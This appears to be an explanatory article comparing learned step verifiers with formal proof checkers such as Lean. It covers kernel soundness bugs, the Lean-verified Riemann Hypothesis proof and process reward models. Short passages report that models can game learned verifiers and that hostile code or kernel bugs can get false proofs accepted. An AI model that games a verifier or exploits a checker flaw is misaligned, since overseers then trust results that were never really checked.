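# Learned verifiers and formal proof checking for machine reasoning

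## What it means to check a chain of reasoning

When a large language model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before its final answer. This reasoning can go wrong partway through, and longer chains are more likely to contain an error. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify*, a theoretical study of step-by-step checking, that a model with probability α of getting each next step right may have a probability of only α^L of getting L steps right in a row. At α = 0.9, that is about 53% for six steps and about 0.5% for fifty.

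The steps in a chain of reasoning need checking, but models now produce far too much text for people to check all of it. Two main kinds of program can do this work. A proof assistant checks arguments mechanically, but only if they are written in a formal language. A learned verifier, which is a model trained on examples of reasoning, can read ordinary prose but sometimes makes mistakes.

### One argument, with and without a fault

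One example is the problem of deciding whether √2 is rational, meaning equal to a fraction of two whole numbers, and proving the answer. The classic solution can be written in six steps.

1. Suppose that √2 = n/m, where n and m are positive whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Squaring both sides gives n² = 2m², so n² is even.
3. A whole number whose square is even is itself even, so n = 2k for some whole number k.
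4. Substituting gives 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m² is even.
5. By the fact in step 3, m is even too.
6. So n and m share the factor 2, which contradicts step 1. Hence √2 is not rational.

The problem together with this ordered list of steps is a reasoning trace, and the model that writes the steps is the generator. The length of a step is a matter of convention. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) think of a step as a few tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and one of their sample steps is the opening supposition of this proof. A step need not be mathematical. In *Verify to Amplify*, it can also be the booking of a particular flight in a travel plan.

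Now suppose that a generator writes the first three steps as above and continues like this:

4. Substituting gives 2k² = 2m², so k² = m².
5. Both numbers are positive, so k = m, and therefore n = 2m.
6. Then √2 = n/m = 2, which is false because 2² is 4. This is a contradiction, so √2 is not rational.

The new step 4 is wrong because the square of 2k is 4k², not 2k². Substitution does not give the equation in that step, although a logician could object that every statement eventually follows inside a proof by contradiction. The algebra after the error is correct, and the trace reaches the true answer.

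### The verifier and the first faulty step

A verifier is a procedure that takes a problem and the opening steps of a trace, called a prefix, and returns YES or NO on the last step of that prefix. Balcan and colleagues write it as a function h, where h(x, s₁, …, sᵢ) should be YES if step sᵢ is a legitimate inference from the problem x and the steps before it, and NO if it is not. This definition assumes that one can judge each step from the problem and the preceding text alone.

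To check a whole trace, one runs the verifier on every prefix in turn: the first step alone, then the first two steps, and so on to the end. If every run returns YES, the verifier accepts the trace. Otherwise it rejects the trace and reports the position of the first NO as the first faulty step:

first faulty step = the smallest i for which h(x, s₁, …, sᵢ) = NO.

A perfect verifier returns YES six times on the correct proof that √2 is irrational. On the faulty version, it returns YES three times and then NO, and reports "step 4".

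The verifier's outputs for steps 5 and 6 of the faulty version make no difference, and Balcan and colleagues allow a correct verifier to output anything once the prefix contains a fault. One reason is that later outputs cannot change which NO came first. The other is that after a fault it is no longer clear what counts as a correct step. For example, "k = m" follows from the line above, but that line is wrong. People who label traces disagree on how to label such steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-level checking on difficult mathematics, counts a step that rests on an earlier error as incorrect. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a separate category, the accumulation error, for steps whose only fault is that they depend on an earlier mistake. Under that scheme, the bad substitution would be a mathematical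 error and "k = m" an accumulation error. Both conventions put the first fault at step 4.

The definition doesn't specify what makes an inference legitimate. Balcan and colleagues leave that to an oracle, such as a human expert, whose judgments the verifier has to reproduce. The choice of oracle matters for step 3 of the proof, which asserts without proof that a number with an even square is even. The step would be accepted under the criteria that Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used to label errors in machine-written physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, but a stricter oracle would require a proof. They define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. A plausible claim is not an error just because its justification is incomplete, and neither is an approach that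 the model tries and then drops, provided it asserts nothing false along the way.

Even with written rules, people disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators scored 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct 93% of the time and on whether the trace contained an error 86% of the time. They named the same first faulty step only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighboring steps count as agreement. The sample is small, but it suggests that the "true" error location researchers use to score a verifier is somewhat uncertain.

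### Right answer, valid steps, finished proof

The faulty proof above would pass any check that compares only the final answer with a known solution. Models produce similar traces in practice. Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, which gave 237 traces. The final answer was correct in 154 traces, but 24 of those (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. This figure is approximate because the lead author had to decide the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases.

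People and models can easily confuse checking an answer with checking the steps that lead to it. In the same study, eight language models looked for errors in the traces, with and without access to the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of traces with a wrong conclusion that they flagged by 30 percentage points. For traces with a right conclusion and a hidden error, there was no sign of improvement (an estimated fall of 8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3). Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false "correct answers". When the false answer matched a trace's own wrong conclusion, the share of these traces flagged was 66 points lower than when the models had the true answer. When it contradicted a flawless trace, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the model placed the alleged error at a step in the middle of the argument. So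 a model may name a specific step as faulty even when it has only compared conclusions.

A trace can also be free of errors and prove nothing of interest. Here is one:

1. Suppose that √2 = n/m, where n and m are positive whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then n² = 2m².
3. Then 3n² = 6m².
4. Then 5n² = 10m².

A verifier that judges only validity should return YES for every step that follows from the earlier ones, so a trace could go on forever without completing the proof. Balcan and colleagues state in both papers that their definition does not cover whether it does. One remedy they mention is an oracle that accepts a step only if it is valid and makes progress, much as a teacher grading homework expects each line to be correct and useful. Another is to fix the goal in advance and accept an argument only once it reaches that goal, as proof assistants do.

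### Proof assistants, kernels and autoformalization

A proof assistant is software for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs mechanically. The best known in this field is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. A Lean user states a theorem, which becomes the goal, then transforms the goal with commands called tactics until nothing remains to prove.

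The tutorial *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026) works through the argument about √2 in full. Its theorem and its first step look like this beside their English:

| English | Lean |
|---|---|
| Theorem: there are no natural numbers m and n such that 2m² = n² and m and n have no common factor. | `theorem sqrt2_irrat : ¬ ∃ m n : ℕ, 2 * m ^ 2 = n ^ 2 ∧ Nat.Coprime m n` |
| Step 1: Suppose that there are such m and n. | `rintro ⟨m, n, hmn, hcop⟩` |

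The symbol ¬ means "not", ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", and ℕ means the natural numbers. The tactic `rintro` splits the supposition into named parts: the two numbers m and n, the fact `hmn` that 2m² = n², and the fact `hcop` that the numbers have no common factor. Later lines can use a fact only if an earlier line has established it. In the tutorial, deleting the lines that prove m is even makes the build fail with the message that `hm`, the name of the missing fact, is unknown. The Lean proof also has to justify the claim that a number with an even square is even, by citing a library theorem that a prime that divides a power of a number also divides the number.

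Lean users write proofs in a convenient shorthand, which Lean translates before the final check. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the Lean reference manual, Lean parses the text, expands abbreviations, and translates the result into a much simpler and fully explicit core language, where a proof is a single object called the proof term. The kernel, a small part of the program, performs the final check and, in the manual's words, "does nothing other than check proof terms". A bug in an elaborate tactic therefore cannot by itself get a bad proof accepted. Rocq, another proof assistant, also has a large, convenient outer layer and a small trusted core. Its documentation calls this division the de Bruijn criterion.

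None of this helps with a chain of thought in English until someone has translated it into the language of a proof assistant. Autoformalization is the attempt to have a program translate ordinary mathematical text in this way. The program has to translate the problem as well as the proof, and Balcan and colleagues remarked in 2025 that just formalizing an informal problem statement can be challenging. The theorem in the table illustrates the difficulty. It states a fact about natural numbers without mentioning √2 or rational numbers, and the irrationality of √2 follows by a short argument that any mathematician would supply automatically. *Elementary Number Theory*, a chapter of *Mathematics in Lean*, proves a nearly identical statement, then notes that a proper irrationality theorem should be about √2 and the rationals, and that even the step from integers to natural numbers takes some effort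 to prove formally.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a faulty step or trace, and complete if it accepts all correct ones, or a stated fraction of them. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier that always returns NO is sound and one that always returns YES is complete.

For whole traces, Balcan and colleagues say that a verifier makes a soundness mistake when it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake when it places the fault too early. On the faulty proof about √2, a verifier that reports step 5, or reports no fault, has made a soundness mistake because it accepted the bad substitution. A verifier that reports step 3 has made a completeness mistake because it rejected a correct step, even though it was right to reject the trace.

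After a soundness mistake, the generator builds on a false step, while after a completeness mistake it can often try again. Balcan and colleagues therefore prioritize soundness in high-stakes uses such as law and medicine. But completeness mistakes become more likely over long traces, and wrongly rejecting one step is enough to reject the whole argument. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will accept about 89% of correct six-step traces but only 36% of correct fifty-step ones.

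Soundness and completeness have a different meaning in logic, where they describe a deductive system, that is, a set of axioms and rules. The system is sound if every sentence it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true sentence (in the standard technical sense, every sentence true under all interpretations of its symbols). These properties concern what can be proved, whereas a verifier's soundness and completeness concern whether it judges given pieces of reasoning correctly. A checker may accept every correct proof in some system of arithmetic and reject every incorrect one, and there will still be truths of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

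### The question and three answers to it

The dispute is over which kind of verifier should decide whether to accept machine-written reasoning. One view is that only a formal checker should decide, and that a prose argument remains a conjecture about a proof until someone has translated it into a language like Lean and a kernel has accepted it.

Another approach is to check the reasoning with a learned verifier. Balcan and colleagues argue that formal methods do not directly extend to many areas where people use language models. They try to establish mathematically how many examples a verifier needs before it rarely makes mistakes, or before it makes no soundness mistakes at all.

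The remaining answer is that formal checking and learned verification must be combined. A kernel would check whatever can be formalized, and a learned verifier would judge the rest, including whether the formal version preserves the meaning of the original text.

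## The view that only a proof checker can certify a proof

The case for formal checking starts from the fact that long proofs are hard for people to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and then said they were "99% sure". Hales wanted more certainty, so in January 2003 he announced a project to have a machine check the proof, which he finished in August 2014.

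Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who later became one of the best-known users of Lean, thinks the problem is general. In a 2019 Vice interview, *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, he complained that new proofs cite so many long earlier ones that mathematicians accept them on the authority of senior colleagues. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions for n above 2. Buzzard believed that nobody had ever known every detail of its proof, and that mathematicians accepted it because "the elders have decreed that the proof is OK". He thought there was a small chance that some great result depends on a mistake.

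Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), presented the software in a talk as the solution to this "trust bottleneck". If a machine has checked every step, people can build on each other's work without fear of a hidden mistake. Language models make the argument more pressing, because they have no reputation to go by. In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that when strangers claim to have proved a conjecture, the mathematician Terence Tao tells them to check it in Lean first. Some companies hold the same view. Mehta reported in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Carina Hong's startup, Axiom Math, wants to build a body of verified mathematics that AI agents can rely on when they write software and do science.

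Lean's developers state the boldest version of this view on its home page, where they write that its small kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Nobody could say that about a referee or a learned verifier, because their reliability has to be estimated from past performance. The developers' claim is too strong, but it is close to true under conditions that can be listed.

### From a line of Lean to an accepted theorem

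A beginner's tutorial, *The Math Is Haunted* on the blog overreacted, opens with about the smallest theorem one can state in Lean:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The theorem's statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and its proof comes after the `:=`. Here, `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof the user has not written yet. Replacing `by sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, completes the theorem.

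Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In programming, types limit where an expression can be used. For example, 2 has the type "natural number", and a function that takes a number can't be applied to a piece of text. In Lean, `2 = 2` is also a type, and its members are the proofs that 2 equals 2. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so if `h` is such a function and `p` is a proof of P, then `h p` is a proof of Q. Checking whether a proof is valid therefore means checking whether an expression has the type its author gave it.

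The first stage is elaboration, which translates the user's shorthand into a proof term. Given `rfl`, the elaborator infers that the equation concerns natural numbers and that both sides are 2, then produces the term `Eq.refl 2`. Given the `rintro` line from the √2 proof, it produces the opening of a function that takes m, n and two facts about them as inputs. Elaboration may involve long searches and may run user-written programs.

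The kernel then receives the statement and the finished term. It computes the type of every part of the term and checks that each function is applied to an input of the type it expects. When two types look different, the kernel reduces them to check whether they are equal. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 passes because both sides reduce to the same number. If the type of the whole term matches the statement, the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs may cite it.

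In the faulty proof about √2, the generator replaced n by 2k and wrote 2k² = 2m². The substitution yields a term of type (2k)² = 2m². No calculation turns (2k)² into 2k² when k is unknown, so the term does not have the type that the next line requires. Lean rejects it, normally during elaboration, and the kernel would reject it if the elaborator let it through.

### The three axioms and the placeholder

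Proof terms can also cite axioms, which in Lean are named statements that the kernel accepts without a proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

| Axiom | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking a member of any type that has at least one |
| `Quot.sound` | Treating related objects as equal after grouping them by the relation |

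A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of any proof and only prints a warning, which lets people work on a long argument piece by piece. The `sorry` placeholder relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which every statement follows. A user can also declare the desired theorem as a new axiom and then "prove" the theorem in one line.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, exposes both tricks. It lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by the lemmas it cites. The list contains `sorryAx` for the unfinished `two_eq_two` and is empty for the version with `rfl`.

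The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have a proof, requires that the code be in a proper Lean repository, that the repository compile, and that the proof use only the standard axioms. It also includes a check that the build covers the file with the main theorem, since a build can succeed without compiling that file. Lean's users agree on the permitted axioms before anyone submits a proof, whereas a learned verifier may have to infer from examples what its readers allow.

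### What one has to trust

After a successful check, a reader who wants to believe the theorem still has to trust that Lean's rules and its three axioms are consistent. The reader also has to trust the kernel's code, the compiler that builds it and the hardware that runs it. Finally, the formal statement and every definition it uses must mean what their English names suggest, because the kernel cannot check whether a definition labeled "prime" picks out the prime numbers.

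This list leaves out the proof's author, the tactics, the search programs and any language model that helped. Whether a proof comes from a careful student, a lucky guess or a month of automated search, it ends up as a proof term, and the kernel checks every proof term the same way. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is just checking another's work. It answers that the two are very different kinds of software, since a language model works statistically and the kernel follows its rules exactly.

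Who wrote a proof can still matter, because a Lean file can run code while it compiles, and hostile code in the same process can tamper with the check. Lean's team concede in the release notes for version 4.32.1 that such code has "blunter" ways to get a bad proof accepted than any kernel bug. The remedy is to export the proof as inert data and check it elsewhere. A tool called Comparator does this using a challenge file, which the skeptic can write. The file contains the theorem's statement, with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof. Comparator confirms that the submitted proof is for exactly this statement and uses only permitted axioms, and it runs one or more kernels on the export.

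### Bugs in the kernel

One objection is that the kernel is itself software and can have bugs. People found several in 2026. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered using the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let hostile code get any theorem accepted, but only if the code ran inside the kernel's own process, so Comparator was safe.

In the next and worse case, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July that contained no `sorry` and that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the error to the way the kernel handled certain types that contain themselves inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of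 trees. If such a type had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the kernel dropped the parameter from a helper type it builds and never checked it. Putting a nonsensical expression in that position made it possible to prove False, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to this core and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour.

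Comparator did not protect against this, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2. The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The proof exploited both Lean's bug, which nanoda didn't have, and a different bug in nanoda that had been fixed a week earlier.

Then in September, Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical few-line proof with Lean's check marks next to it. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

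Lean's developers reply that nobody should rely on one kernel. The rules are public, so anyone can write another checker, and two checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. The Collatz case partly supports them, since it took two unrelated bugs to get past two programs. But this reasoning works best against accidental errors. An author who can test a proof against every checker beforehand can look for a combination of faults that defeats them all, and AI models have become good at finding faults. Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that discoveries of such faults spiked briefly in 2026 after years with very few. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

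A stronger reply is to prove that a checker is correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote and verified under Breitner's close supervision. The correctness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The accepted statements can therefore be interpreted as facts about sets, and they cannot contradict each other unless set theory contradicts itself. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and also answers doubts about Lean's logic. The proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now matter only if it occurred in two unrelated compilers.

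Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. This would do harm only if a fault in the official kernel let through a flawed correctness proof and the resulting flaw in con-leche admitted the false theorem in question. That is possible, but much less likely than a referee missing a line.

### How far models now write formal proofs

Until recently, the best argument against this view was that hardly anyone had the time to formalize their proofs. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* in August 2025 that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when the definitions it needs are already in the computer. Formalizing large results depended on volunteers. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers with a few free hours at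 the weekend working on the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes thin out among larger numbers, by following a map of the proof one goal at a time.

Models changed this within about a year. Buzzard had planned a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. According to de Moura, Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when people asked whether AI would help, and some months later an AI system completed the formalization in 11 days. Anthropic's formalization is over 13 million lines of Lean. Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean's users had built over years, had 2.5 million at the time.

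In November, Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, an online reference work of roughly 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of formal mathematics. The company gave the agents a loose structure and let them find their own tasks in parallel, and one of its Lean experts initially taught them what good formalization looks like.

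In both cases, people had already written the proofs and the models translated them. OpenAI went further in September, when it announced an AI-made solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community ran the proof through their own checkers, and it passed, but mathematicians still argue over whether the theorem answers the original question.

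Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty because models write far more verbosely than people do. Still, the claim that models cannot write formal proofs is no longer a serious objection to requiring them. Problems on Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization are now meant to be hard but usually not open, and Comparator checks every submitted solution.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, put a four-page note on his personal website. He wrote that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. With the note came some 17 million lines of Lean and no proof for humans to read. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported, Alpöge thought a written version would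 be unreadable, and spoke of a machine-made draft of more than 250,000 pages. (He later apologized for a joke about that figure, so it may not mean much.)

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and pointed doubters to the Lean code.

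Almost everything a referee normally relies on was missing. There was no paper, and the author did not fully understand his own argument. The newspaper expected the checks to take weeks.

They took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on 21 November, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. They followed four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier for any claim of this kind: whether the theorem is stated correctly, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

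Alpöge had not written the formal statement. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well over a year before the proof. It fits on one line:

| Lean | English |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | at which the zeta function is zero, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
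| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and other than 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is 1/2. |

The clause about 1 is there because the zeta function has no finite value at that point, while every Lean function must have a value everywhere. According to the joint statement, unnamed experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition carefully. Community members then put the formal statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

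Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept the most detailed public log. He recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted its 1.47 million declarations in a little over three minutes on 64 threads. Another checker, lean4lean, passed every module, although five had to be rerun with a higher step limit after hitting the default.

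The con-leche and con-ron versions that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict on the proof because it contains a kind of type that they did not support, and Sutherland used a newer build of con-leche. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the full export, but does not identify whose run had finished. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) noted that the official kernel's check of the full export was still running on Sutherland's machine on 22 November. The kernel had already replayed every module separately. Sutherland also compiled the library under version 4.33.1, which has the string bug that Ilunga demonstrated. Nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime, so that bug cannot explain why Nanoda accepted the proof.

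Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But the verdict does not rest on Claude's word. Bailey wrote nanoda, third parties contributed checkers in other languages, and dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Sutherland put the probability that something is wrong at "approximately zero", and on this evidence it is hard to see where a mistake could be, unless all these programs share an undiscovered flaw.

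The joint statement of the certified result covers the classical hypothesis. The other theorems in Sutherland's log include the analogous claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but none extends to broader families.

Soon afterwards, volunteers who mapped the proof's code found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it, and that the rest builds tools, many of them new to Lean. Automatic deletion of unused code removed at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, then rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude. They expanded the definitions into one long proof, simplified it across the old module boundaries, and reorganized it, replacing some of the mathematics with new arguments. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Several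 kernels accepted the result, but at the time of that report, no mathematician had read it from start to finish.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules call for publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

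### Cost, coverage and unformalized text

People who hold this view concede that formal proof requires extra labor and computing. De Moura recalls that at Microsoft, proving a program correct used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. Models have cut the human labor, but machines now have to process the output. The original Riemann library took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, and rechecking the export with Comparator takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura writes that some Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and that current external kernels cannot handle libraries that large.

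Coverage is a harder limit, because nobody can check a theorem before someone has defined the objects it is about. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom Math described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics before his company's translation of the Stacks Project. More definitions can fill such gaps, but they help less with a travel plan, a diagnosis or a legal argument, where people have not agreed on axioms and much of the reasoning concerns facts about the world. A proof checker returns no verdict on such material or on untranslated English proofs. As a verifier, it is therefore sound but has very low completeness on the text that models actually write.

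The kernel also certifies only the theorem that Alpöge's library proves. It does not check his four-page note, in which he warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who advises the Lean FRO, calls the computer "way pickier than I am" and expects that a proof it accepts will very probably satisfy him too. But in the Associated Press report that HeadTopics republished as *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he did not yet understand the proof and would have to do that work himself.

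## The view that the verifier should be learned

A proof checker cannot check ordinary prose, and most machine-written reasoning is prose. Writing a checker for prose by hand would require a list of rules for what counts as a good step, and in most fields nobody has such a list. Experts in those fields can still recognize a bad step. The case for a learned verifier is that it can learn from experts' judgments of examples, without needing the rules.

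Medicine is one such field. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a verifier for clinical notes written by language models. In one of its examples, the plan for a patient with neck strain lists ibuprofen, an ice pack, a heat wrap and a neck brace. The plan is plausible, but the model made up some of the treatments, and the verifier gave the step a 0.0067 probability of being right. The step contradicts only what happened to the patient, so no rule of inference would expose the error.

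Researchers have built similar verifiers for other fields. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a protocol for a biology experiment and predicts the type of error. *PRO-Step* (2026) deals with systems that look up documents while they reason, where a step can follow logically from the earlier ones and still fail because the retrieved passages do not support it.

Written criteria, where they exist, are usually meant for people to apply. *VersaPRM* (2025), a verifier for many subjects, counts a step as good only if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and insightful, which includes showing "reasonable problem-solving direction". A teacher can apply that standard, but it is hard to see how to program it. Even for grade-school arithmetic, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people label the steps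 because they knew of no reliable program for the job. The criteria may even be private to one user. Balcan and colleagues suggest that a verifier could learn which actions a particular user finds acceptable and use this to guide a model.

In May 2025, Balcan and colleagues also argued that formalizing even the statement of a problem can be hard, and that language models were "simply not good enough" to solve complex problems formally. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference that year kept both claims.

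The claim about ability is now much weaker. Shao, Luo and colleagues reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) that Seed-Prover, a system for writing formal proofs, had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They added that such systems could now produce substantially more valid formal proofs with the same amount of computing. The difficulty with problem statements remains, and outside mathematics the argument never depended much on how well models write Lean.

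*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned verifiers are opaque, that models can game them, and that scoring every step fixes neither problem. It proposes checking each operation with code that a computer derives from the operation's declared input and output types, so nobody has to label steps. But this works only if the reasoning consists of operations with declared types, unlike the reasoning in a clinical note.

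### From final answers to single steps

Early learned verifiers for mathematics graded whole solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. They trained a generator on the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each one, and labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

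The labels are easy to produce, but they count flawed reasoning, such as the faulty proof about √2, as correct whenever it reaches the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues also saw signs that their verifier did not check very thoroughly. It still worked well when it was much smaller than the generator, which suggested to them that it relied on fairly coarse cues. Results also got worse when it chose among more than 400 solutions. The team reasoned that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

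A process reward model scores each step instead. To train one, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark were labeled correct and later ones incorrect. The team threw out about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

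They then had one generator write 96 solutions to each test problem and compared ways of choosing among them:

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answer | Bad step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Verifier with final-answer labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Verifier with step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last column gives the share of right answers in which human raters found at least one incorrect step. Both verifiers beat voting, but the step labels added little. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the noise, since the figure for the step-label verifier is 0.5% if both raters must see the error and 6.5% if only one must.

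Uesato and colleagues even found that verifiers trained on final-answer labels agreed better with human step labels than with the final-answer labels themselves. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K. Another possible reason for the similar results is that the step-label verifier started training from the final-answer verifier's parameters, because the annotated data set was small.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a clearer result in 2023 with harder problems and far more labels. They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Training on step labels clearly worked better than training on final-answer labels, and the system trained on step labels solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. *PRO-Step* credits this work as the first to show that step-level verification improves mathematical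 reasoning.

Few groups can afford 800,000 human labels, so researchers began to derive step labels from final answers. In systems such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, a model completes a partial solution many times, and the score of the partial solution's last step is the share of completions that reach the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids these repeated completions. It trains a verifier on final answers to estimate, after each step, the chance of reaching the right answer, and looks for sudden drops in this score. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after a step, the relative change is −50%, and if this drop exceeds a chosen threshold, *AutoPSV* labels the step as the first error.

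Labels of this kind measure whether a step helps reach the answer, not whether it is valid. In the faulty proof about √2, the wrong equation leads to the right conclusion two steps later. A model that continued from that equation would often conclude that √2 is irrational, so the invalid step would get a high score.

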